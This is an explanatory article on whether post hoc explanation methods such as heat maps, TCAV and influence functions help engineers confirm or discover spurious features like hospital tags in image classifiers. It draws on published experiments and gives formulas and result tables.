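# Confirming Suspected Spurious Features and Discovering Unknown Ones with Explanations

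## The difference between confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and it can score well by using any pattern that correlates with the labels, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Engineers use explanation methods, which examine what drives a trained model's outputs, partly to catch this problem before the model goes into service. Some methods draw a heat map over the image, and others list the training images that mattered most for one prediction. An engineer may want to check whether the model relies on a pattern that somebody already suspects, or to find a pattern that nobody has thought of, and a method that works well for the first task can be of little use for the second.

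*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who trains networks to detect knee arthritis from radiographs. She receives a finished ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers) that a hospital is about to deploy. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs.

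If she suspects the tag, she can paste it onto radiographs that lack it and count how many predictions change, which requires no explanation method. She can also cover the tag where it occurs, or make a heat map for a tagged radiograph and look at the corner containing the tag. If she does not suspect it, she can still page through heat maps, but she has no reason to choose one radiograph over another and does not know what to look for. If none of the radiographs she opens has a tag, no heat map will highlight one. High accuracy on the hospital's own test images will not reveal the problem either, as long as the tag goes with the diagnosis there too.

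In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) worked with 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. Their heat maps showed that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the edge of the picture. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals.

### What makes a feature spurious

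A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. This definition closely follows Adebayo and colleagues. Such a feature is an artifact, like the hospital tag, if it came from how people collected the data or if an experimenter planted it on purpose.

The part about prediction is plain statistics. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, writes it as an inequality between probabilities under the training data, for a label $y$ and an attribute $a$:

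$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

Knowing a spurious attribute changes the odds of the label, but so does knowing a meaningful one. A hospital tag and a narrowed joint space can both help predict arthritis, and only the tag should be ignored. Deciding whether an attribute is meaningfully connected to the label requires knowledge from outside the data.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why with a toy grammar for food reviews. Every sentence has a subject (the pizza, the sushi), a linking phrase (is, isn't) and an adjective (delicious, disappointing). Only the linking phrase and the adjective determine whether the review is positive. But the grammar produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, about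 nine in ten pizza reviews are positive, but the correlation is spurious in the classic sense because swapping pizza for sushi in any review would not change its sentiment.

"Delicious" also correlates with the label, and so does "isn't" under most settings of the grammar. Correlations alone don't distinguish the dish from the adjective. To distinguish them, we need to know that changing the dish doesn't change the verdict on the food, which is a causal claim that someone has to supply. The toy grammar can even hide a real cause. If negation and adjectives are exactly balanced, neither predicts the label by itself, although together they determine it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge.

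Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed a sample of the literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. The rest judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, holds up on new data, would be used by a human, or does social or ethical harm. The metal token fails all four tests, which makes it an easy example. Other correlations can fail one standard and meet another. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious to a statistician. A model that predicted tides from moonlight might still do fairly well. The definition above is closest to the relevance standard.

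In medicine, the outside knowledge is clinical. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist instructing developers to flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may occur alongside it because of workflow or equipment. One example is an instrument that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease.

On its own, an explanation can therefore show at best that the model relies on some feature. Deciding whether that reliance is a fault takes knowledge of knees and hospitals, and the engineer may need a radiologist's help. The decision is so easy for a printed tag that the engineer would hardly notice making it, but it would be the hard part for a faint texture along the edge of a bone.

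### Three kinds of explanation and what the user must supply

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of methods that take quite different inputs. The difference matters a good deal to someone who doesn't know what they are looking for.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The basic version, on which several others build, is the input gradient of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that the network computes for class $c$ on image $I$. If the network were linear, the score would be a weighted sum of pixels, and the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

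$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes every entry of $w$. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot. The other attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested are variations on this. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through.

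The user supplies a model, an image and a class. Whether attribution helps her discover a fault depends on the image and class she chooses, even though it seems suited to discovery because she doesn't have to name a feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise that, to confirm reliance on a visible artifact, she needs images that contain the artifact and must compute the map for the class associated with it. An engineer who suspects the tag knows how to meet both conditions, but one who doesn't can meet them only by luck or by looking at a great many maps.

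A map concerns one image, while a fault is a claim about the model in general, and people tend to move from one to the other without noticing. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how badly this kind of generalization can fail on a sentiment classifier. In one review, the word "memorable" received an attribution of 0.48, the highest in the sentence, which suggests that strongly positive words get high scores. Stated as a rule, words more positive than "memorable" should score between 0.48 and 1, but this held for only 3.1% of the words the rule covered. Making the rule correct for 90% of them required widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which left it almost uninformative.

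Concept activation works from the other end, with an idea in the user's head. In TCAV, the method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, the user first collects examples of a concept, say photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs for contrast. Some of the authors' own experiments used as few as 30 images. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector $v_C^l$. Now take an image $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that turns activations at that layer into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the derivative of the score along the concept vector:

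$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". Any batch of images will produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from one half.

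They rightly present this as hypothesis testing, since the user supplies the concept, the examples, the layer and the class before she gets a number. For a task of judging age from hand radiographs, Adebayo and colleagues had a radiologist mark regions such as the wrist and the finger joints, and used these as concepts. Each bar in a chart of the results is a separate test of one concept, though together the bars can look like a survey of what the model uses. The chart would omit a hospital tag that nobody had thought to test, even if the model relied on it.

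A test for a named concept may partly measure something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept vectors from linear classifiers often rely heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. If all the engineer's tagged examples came from one scanner, her "tag" vector might well partly represent the scanner.

Training point ranking goes back to the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would happen to a prediction if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every example would answer that exactly, at a prohibitive cost. They give the example $z$ a tiny amount of extra weight instead, work out how the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift, and follow the shift through to the loss on a test example. If $g(z)$ stands for the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect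 to the parameters, taken at $\hat\theta$, the influence comes to:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,g(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

The two gradients give the direction in which each example would move the parameters. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much a change in that direction would raise the loss on the other training examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a positive value means $z$ is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the test loss, and a negative value means $z$ helps. Removing one of $n$ examples changes the test loss by roughly $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex training loss at its minimum. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption, though Koh and Liang found the approximation still informative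 for them. Adebayo and colleagues avoided the problem by computing influence on a linear model trained to imitate the network.

Here the user supplies a labelled test example and the whole training set. An engineer who receives a finished model may not have the training set. If she does, she must pick a radiograph with a tag, look through the top of the ranking, and notice that those radiographs also have tags. The ranking does not mark the tag. She will see ten radiographs of knees with the same grade of arthritis, as she would if the model were good.

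### Confirmation, recognition and discovery

The three tasks differ in the role the feature plays in the procedure. In confirmation, it is an input. The user has already named the feature and tests whether the model relies on it. In recognition, it is on a list of candidates supplied to the user, who picks out the spurious ones. In discovery, it is an output. By the end, the user can name a feature that she had not named before or seen on a list. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between inputs and outputs for concepts in language models.

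Recognition needs its own name because it is easily mistaken for confirmation or discovery. Adebayo and colleagues' advice to know the spurious concept before using TCAV describes confirmation. But suppose a colleague draws up the chart, with "hospital tag" as one of ten bars, and passes it to the engineer, who never suspected the tag. She reads the label, sees a tall bar and understands. This is recognition, since it was the colleague who thought of tags. The surgical checklist has developers audit data against predefined lists of confounders. Such a list helps in the same way and has the same limit, since it covers only faults its writers had already encountered.

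Confirmation usually follows discovery. An engineer who has come to suspect the tag should still paste it onto clean radiographs to see whether the model's predictions change, because a heat map can highlight a tag that the model ignores. *UNMASK* follows this sequence by design. It looks for artifacts in the data, then runs a causal test to find which ones the classifier uses, because a model may exploit only some of them.

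Writers use "unknown" in at least three senses. A feature may be unknown to this user, unfamiliar as a concept, so that nobody has a ready word for it, or invisible, in that a person looking at the image would not pick it out as an object or a pattern. The engineer's tag is unknown to her but otherwise ordinary. Peng and colleagues make the same point about surprise, which a researcher may understand without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline.

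Background blur is another mixed case. Adebayo and colleagues planted it as their non-visible artifact, but users know what blur is and can be told to look for it. A stranger case again involves knees. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language people use about AI, describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Something in those images carries the information, but no one knows what it is and, judging by the pictures, no one can see it.

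A user may see the right place in an image and still miss the property that matters. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, warns that a model analysing photographs of the back of the eye may attend to the correct region but use the wrong feature within it, in which case a heat map over that region would look reassuring.

A user may miss a spurious feature because she doesn't know about it, because she can't see it, or because it has no name, and each case calls for a different remedy. If she doesn't know about it, a colleague can simply tell her. If she can't see it, telling her helps only if she also has a test that doesn't rely on her eyes, such as adding blur and recounting the predictions. If it has no name, a colleague has no way to tell her about it. So when an experiment finds that people miss an "unknown" artifact, it matters which of these conditions the experimenters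 set up.

The definitions are harder to apply in some cases. An engineer might suspect only "something in the background". If she masks everything except the joint and the predictions collapse, she has confirmed that the model depends on the background, but she has not found the tag. It seems best to say that a suspicion covers exactly what the user could have tested before she saw any output. Finding the tag would then still count as a discovery, though she now has a much smaller space to search. Zech and colleagues were arguably in this position. They set out to learn whether models carry over from one hospital to another, which is already a suspicion about hospitals but does not mention metal tokens.

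An engineer with no prior suspicion who sees a bright patch in the corner of a radiograph's heat map and says "of course, the tag" has made a discovery. It may feel like recognition because the tag was already familiar, but no one had listed it for her as a possible fault, and the heat map only scores pixels, so she had to identify the tag herself. If a colleague chose that radiograph because it had a tag, though, the colleague had already done part of the finding, and a study that selects its images this way will make the method look better than it is.

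Some newer methods produce a list of described candidate features from the model or the data, and a person reviews the list. The person recognizes a spurious feature on the list, but the method and the person together may discover one, provided that nobody supplied it at the start.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Much of the hope that explanations can find unsuspected faults goes back to a demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The paper introduced LIME, an attribution method that perturbs an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the predictions near that input. For images, LIME marks the patches that count most towards the predicted class. To test whether this gives people insight, the researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no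 husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

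The researchers had built the fault themselves, so they were neither discovering it nor confirming a suspicion. No one had told the students about snow, so formally, their task was discovery. But 12 of them had already included snow among their guesses before they saw any explanation, most likely because both mistakes made it an obvious guess, and for them the heat maps confirmed a suspicion. At least 13 others mentioned snow only afterwards. Their answers are decent evidence for discovery, but only of a feature that fills half the picture and is easy to name. The scoring was also generous, since a student who said only "background" counted as correct, although that is a less specific finding than "snow".

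Retellings can make the planted fault sound like a discovered one. UCI's account of a talk Singh gave there says that a student built the classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work" at first. The 2016 paper states openly that the authors trained a bad classifier intentionally.

Adebayo and colleagues list the wolf experiment first among the demonstrations that made explanations look effective for finding faults, and they contrast it with several studies in which practitioners struggled to do this with the same kinds of tool. In a talk the year before, *Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging* (2021), Adebayo asked whether these methods can alert a practitioner to a signal she does not know about before the model is in use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability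 methods. The wolf experiment could not have settled whether explanations help people find faults, because all 27 students answered the same questions twice and no comparison group took a second look without the heat maps. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so we cannot know how many would have blamed the snow there too.

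## Confirming that a model uses a suspected artifact

Testing whether explanations expose a fault requires some models known to have the fault and others known to be without it. The wolf experiment had only one classifier, which was bad. Adebayo and colleagues trained both kinds of model on three image tasks and compared their explanations.

### Planting a fault and checking that it took

Their main tool is a spurious contamination function (SCF), which takes an image, its label and an artifact, and adds the artifact if the image belongs to the chosen class. In one case, it adds a hospital tag with the letters MGH to every hand radiograph in the pre-puberty class and no others. A network trained on these images in the usual way can then recognize pre-puberty from the bones or, more easily, from the letters.

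The other two artifacts were a pattern of paired vertical stripes and a Gaussian blur over the background. Each affects a known part of the image, so the researchers knew in advance where a perfect heat map would be bright. Each artifact accompanied only one class. The three tasks were sorting hand radiographs into five stages of growth, from infancy to after puberty (12,282 training images), grading knee arthritis from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images), and telling apart ten breeds of dog. In the knee task, the artifact always accompanied grade 2. The networks were a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and the reported figures are averages over five training runs from different random starting points.

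A network may ignore what the experimenter plants, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. Let $\hat y_\theta(x)$ be the class that a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts for an image $x$ without the artifact. For an artifact $c$ and the class $j$ that it accompanies, the score is:

$$SC_{c,j}(\theta) = P\big[\,\hat y_\theta(\mathrm{SCF}(x,c)) = j \;\big|\; \hat y_\theta(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

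Here the function adds the artifact regardless of the label. Suppose an engineer has 200 untagged knee radiographs that the model does not place in grade 2. If 180 of them move to grade 2 when she pastes in the tag, the score is 0.9. The score excludes images that the model already places in grade 2 because they cannot move into it.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model faulty if its score exceeds 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and clean if its score stays below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class. Their results therefore concern models that rely on an artifact almost completely or hardly at all. A model in which the tag changes the prediction in one case in three would fall into neither group, though a hospital would surely want to know about it. A clean model could also still rely on something that nobody planted.

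### How closely a heat map matches the tag

For each faulty model and each image with the artifact, the researchers drew an ideal heat map that is bright on the artifact and blank everywhere else. Their known spurious signal detection measure, K-SSD, is the similarity between this ideal map and the one that the explanation method produces. For heat maps, they computed it with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard way to compare two pictures. SSIM goes through both pictures in small windows. For a window $a$ in one picture and the matching window $b$ in the other, it is:

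$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ is large when light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable where a window is almost blank. The similarity of the two pictures is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They report that two pictures of random noise score below 0.00023.

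With the tag as the artifact, K-SSD ranged from 0.47 to 0.88:

| Task | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Knee radiographs | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The four methods scored between 0.59 and 0.89 for the stripes on hand radiographs, and much lower for the blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps can show that a model relies on a visible artifact when the user knows what the artifact is. An appendix to their paper gives somewhat different figures for the tag on hand radiographs, from 0.62 to 0.92, so small gaps between methods mean little.

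The K-SSD scale is less reliable than the reading guide suggests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) built artificial heat maps for a toy task with a planted stripe. An ideal map scored 1.000 on K-SSD, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The formula suggests this can happen because an ideal map is blank nearly everywhere. If the noise is faint, the constants dominate the numerator and denominator in every blank window and push the fraction towards 1. The constants do not raise the score this way when noise is compared with other noise. Interpreting a K-SSD of 0.7 therefore requires a comparison.

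A natural baseline is a clean model given the same tagged pictures. On dog photographs, the input gradient of clean models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for faulty models. A bright tag on one heat map is therefore some reason to investigate, but it doesn't confirm that the model uses the tag.

Guided Backpropagation has the highest figures in the table, but they are perhaps the least justified. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to chest radiographs with an enlarged heart. They varied the share of these radiographs that had the artifact from 0% to 100%, and measured how much of the artifact fell within the top 10% of the heat map's pixels. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the artifact.

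SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among patches of the image, did much better on the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because a small tag is likely to fit inside the patches that SHAP scores. So even when the user can name and see the artifact, the result depends on whether the method divides the image in a way that suits it.

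### Testing a named concept and ranking training images

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues added an artifact as a concept alongside the six clinical ones for hand radiographs, with 325 images per concept. They trained the linear classifier behind each concept vector 100 times.

They then compared the concept rankings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. The test found a difference for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. TCAV also correctly indicated that clean models did not rely on the artifacts. This matters because a test that came out positive for every model couldn't confirm that a particular model uses an artifact. However, a significance test doesn't measure how many patients the tag would affect.

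Training point ranking gave more mixed results. For test images with the artifact, the faulty models had more training images with that artifact near the top of the ranking. This held for all three artifacts, including the blur. An engineer who knows about the tag could count the tagged images near the top and have decent evidence that the model uses it.

But the researchers also computed a common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. It was higher for the faulty models, which relied on the tag, than for the model that relied on the bones. Only one class has tags, so a ranking that gathers tagged images also gathers images of one class.

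### Two conditions for a valid confirmation

A simplified knee model shows why Adebayo and colleagues' two conditions for a heat map matter: the image must contain the artifact, and the map must be for the class that it accompanies. Suppose the score for grade 2 is the sum of a part $k_2$, which depends only on the joint, and a tag detector $t$ with a positive weight $\beta$. The detector looks only at the corner pixels $I_{\text{corner}}$ and stays at zero until they resemble the tag closely enough. The score for grade 4 depends on the joint alone:

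$$S_2(I) = k_2(I) + \beta\,t(I), \qquad t(I) = \max(0,\; v\cdot I_{\text{corner}} - b), \qquad S_4(I) = k_4(I)$$

With a tag in the corner, the derivative of $S_2$ with respect to the corner pixels is $\beta v$, and an input-gradient map highlights the corner. Without the tag, the detector outputs zero and a slight change to the dark corner does not activate it, so the derivative is also zero. The map for grade 2 then shows only the joint, as it would for a good model, although the model has not changed.

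The engineer can also miss the artifact on a tagged radiograph if she explains the wrong class. Suppose the knee has grade 4 arthritis and the model predicts grade 2 because of the tag. To find out why the model missed grade 4, she computes the map for that class. But $S_4$ does not contain the detector, so the map again highlights only the joint. TCAV would fail in the same way if she tested the tag concept against grade 4, since moving the activations towards "tag" does not change that score.

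A real network might also learn to count the tag as evidence against grade 4, and a map that shows absolute values would then highlight the corner for grade 4 as well. A map can sometimes highlight the corner even when the tag is missing from the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise in which a classifier learns that a white square in the corner means "automobile". For pictures without the square, it recommends Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarser maps from a network's internal feature maps, because the model's attention to that corner can persist. This effect can't be relied on, and even when it occurs, a highlighted empty corner would mean little to someone who had never thought of a square.

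### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Heat maps did much better in an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues cut birds and dogs out of their photographs and put all the birds on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell the two animals apart. It scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had certainly learned to rely on the backgrounds.

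The researchers again used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer on 190 images. The strict version puts all the weight on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed version is this mask multiplied by the heat map for the same background without the animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed version. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the strict version, and the other two scored below 0.1.

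VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, was one of those two. It scored 0.075 on the strict version and 0.98, the best result of all, on the relaxed one. The relaxed version appears to use the tested method's own map of the bare background, so a high score may mean mainly that adding an animal to the scene changes the map little. That is still some evidence that the methods pick up the background, but less than a reader might infer from a score of 0.98.

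Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a model on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animal when there is one. If the network uses both, a faithful heat map should be bright on both, and scoring it against the strict mask would lower its score even though it is correct.

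They add that a background with the dog cut out still contains the dog's outline. A map that is dark on the dog and bright all around it could therefore come from a network that recognizes dogs by their outline, which would be a reasonable method.

Their remedy is to make the original picture useless for the task. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add an artifact determined by the new label. Without using the artifact, a model has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ this limit is 50%, so a model that scores 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the artifact. On models built this way, heat maps did much worse than the 2020 figures would suggest.

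The objection also applies to the later experiment with tags, though less severely. A spurious score above 0.85 means that the tag usually determines the prediction even when the rest of the radiograph points to another class, which is stronger evidence than success on empty backgrounds. But when a tagged hand belongs to a child before puberty, the bones and the tag both support that class, and the model may use both. K-SSD penalizes a map for showing the bones, so a score of 0.65 could come from a poor map of a model that uses only the tag or from a good map of a model that uses both.

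Sun and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty with their chest radiographs. They did not penalize a map for bright pixels outside the artifact, since those might also be correct. They also scored only images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the artifact, so they knew it affected the prediction in each one.

### Adding the artifact and counting what changes

Sun and colleagues picked out those images without using explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues decided which models were faulty in the same way. Both groups added the artifact and counted the changed predictions, then used that count as the standard for judging the heat maps. An engineer who can name the tag can make the same count, so there seems to be little reason for her to rely on a heat map instead. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest comparing outputs on images with and without a known artifact.

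The count also fits the general claim she wants to test. As *EXSUM* notes, people who say that a model relies on a hospital watermark mean that it does so on any image that contains one. She can compute a spurious score over as many images as she chooses to edit, whether the artifact is a blur or a tag.

If she removes the tag from a radiograph of a knee that really has grade 2 arthritis, the joint alone may be enough to keep the prediction the same, even if the model relies heavily on the tag. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem more generally. When either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing one changes nothing. The spurious score avoids the problem by adding the tag to knees of other grades, where the joint cannot produce the same answer. It would also help to record the class scores along with the predicted class, since a tag can shift a score considerably without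 changing the predicted class.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a network may behave unreasonably on images with blacked-out regions, because it never trained on such images. If the predictions change after the engineer paints a black rectangle over the tag, the rectangle itself may be the cause. She can check by covering an equally large patch of empty background. Pasting a tag onto an untagged radiograph is safer, because the result looks like an image the hospital might produce.

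Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, took direct testing a step further and tested the proper evidence and the artifact separately. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then measured accuracy on images with only the clothing, $A_{\text{FG}}$, and on images with only the cue, $A_{\text{SC}}$. The difference shows which kind of evidence the model can use better:

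$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

For a small ResNet, the corner square dominated at every correlation strength tested, even when only half the training images had the square that matched their class. The background and the colour cast became dominant only as the correlation grew stronger. A spurious score with a cutoff at 0.85 would hide these differences.

The same experiment gives a reason not to substitute heat maps for the count. Some models were trained with a penalty that pushed their heat maps towards the clothing. The share of the map on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing moved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. An engineer who has tried to stop a model from reading tags should therefore repeat the count.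 If the heat map has moved from the tag to the joint, the training could have mostly changed the heat map rather than the model's reliance on the tag.

### What an explanation still adds

Some suspected artifacts are hard to add to or remove from an image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Sun and colleagues give the example of age. If the older patients in the training data are more often ill, a classifier may learn to read age from the image, and age can't be removed by erasing part of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues could not cleanly mask out their colour cast because it covered everything, including the clothing. For cues like these, an engineer can compare groups of real images, say from two scanners, but the groups may differ in other ways too. TCAV can at least be tried, since it needs only examples of a concept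 and not an edited version of each image, but its vector may also pick up those other differences.

Heat maps can also make a vague suspicion more precise. Suppose she knows only that the predictions collapse when she covers the left edge of the radiograph. A map may show whether the model responds to the letters, the border or the patient's soft tissue, so she knows what to paste into the next test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of evidence. It planted a patch on pictures of dogs and checked whether the model classified ships with the patch as dogs. It then traced each mistake to the most harmful training image and mapped the influential pixels to see how many fell inside the patch. The change in predictions shows that the model relies on the patch, and the map links that reliance to a place in the image and to particular training data, which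 helps someone who wants to clean the data.

*Mask of Truth* likewise pairs tests on masked medical images with SHAP maps. It also had a radiology resident read the masked chest radiographs, which helps show whether a mask has removed the clinical evidence. If the resident can still make the diagnosis, a model that also makes it may be relying on the remaining clinical evidence rather than an artifact.

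Maps can also help when a shortcut has little effect on accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarizes heat maps over named regions of many images, and in one dataset this revealed reliance on such a shortcut, which might not have shown up in ordinary performance figures. A paired test would probably have detected it, but only if someone had thought to run one on that region.

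When an engineer must rely on an explanation, Zhou and colleagues recommend that she first train another model that is certain to use a known artifact, and check that her method highlights it. For the knee model, she would plant a tag of the same size in the same corner. If the heat map misses that tag, she can't conclude anything from a dark corner in the heat map for the hospital's model.

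## Artifacts that a heat map can show and artifacts it cannot

A hospital tag is about the easiest artifact to find with a heat map, because it sits in one place and an engineer who sees that place highlighted can read the letters. Other artifacts share their pixels with the anatomy, cover the whole image, or consist of something missing. A heat map has only one number per position, so it shows where the model's output is sensitive but not which property matters there, such as colour, texture, sharpness or shape.

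Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, planted an artifact that heat maps could only partly reveal. They trained a classifier to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones and put a watermark in the bottom right corner of every photograph, usually bolder on the smiling faces and more transparent on the others. The heat maps clearly highlighted the watermark. An engineer could learn from them that the watermark matters, but she would still have to work out that its transparency indicates the label. If she compared photographs with and without a watermark, she would be testing the effect of its presence instead of its transparency. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes this as a general limit of heat maps, which highlight an object or a part but don't show whether its colour, pattern or texture affects the classification.

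### A tag, a blur, a colour shift and a missing watermark

Some toy detectors show how much the kind of artifact matters. Real networks are more complicated, but a network could compute any of these.

The tag detector from the knee model is the easy case: on a tagged radiograph, it makes the corner of the map bright.

For a background blur, suppose the score rises as neighbouring background pixels become more alike. Along one row of pixels $I_p$, such a score and its derivative are:

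$$S_{\text{blur}}(I) = -\sum_p (I_p - I_{p+1})^2, \qquad \frac{\partial S_{\text{blur}}}{\partial I_p} = 2\,(I_{p-1} - 2I_p + I_{p+1})$$

In a blurred background, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the derivative of the blur score is close to zero. The input-gradient map is therefore darkest where the blur is strongest, even though the blur produces the score. Integrated Gradients also fails to highlight the blur. It divides the change in score between a starting image and the real image among the pixels, but the starting image is often black and so perfectly smooth, which leaves almost no change in the blur score to divide.

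For a hue shift over a whole colour photograph, suppose the score is the average difference between the red value $R_p$ and the blue value $B_p$ over all $N$ pixels:

$$S_{\text{hue}}(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}(R_p - B_p)$$

Every pixel then has the same derivative, $1/N$ for red and $-1/N$ for blue, so the map is an even grey. The map is correct, since every pixel counts equally, but the engineer would see no pattern in it and might well conclude that the method had failed.

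Suppose a watermark accompanies the positive class, and the score for the negative class is a constant minus the output of a watermark detector. On a picture without the watermark, the detector is inactive, as the tag detector was on an untagged radiograph. The whole heat map is therefore dark, even though the missing watermark is the only reason for the negative prediction.

### Background blur and the ideal map

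Adebayo and colleagues measured how well heat maps show a blur in models that rely on it. On K-SSD, the similarity to an ideal map, the tag had scored between 0.47 and 0.88. The blur scored only between 0.13 and 0.35:

| Task | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee radiographs | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
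| Dog breeds | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

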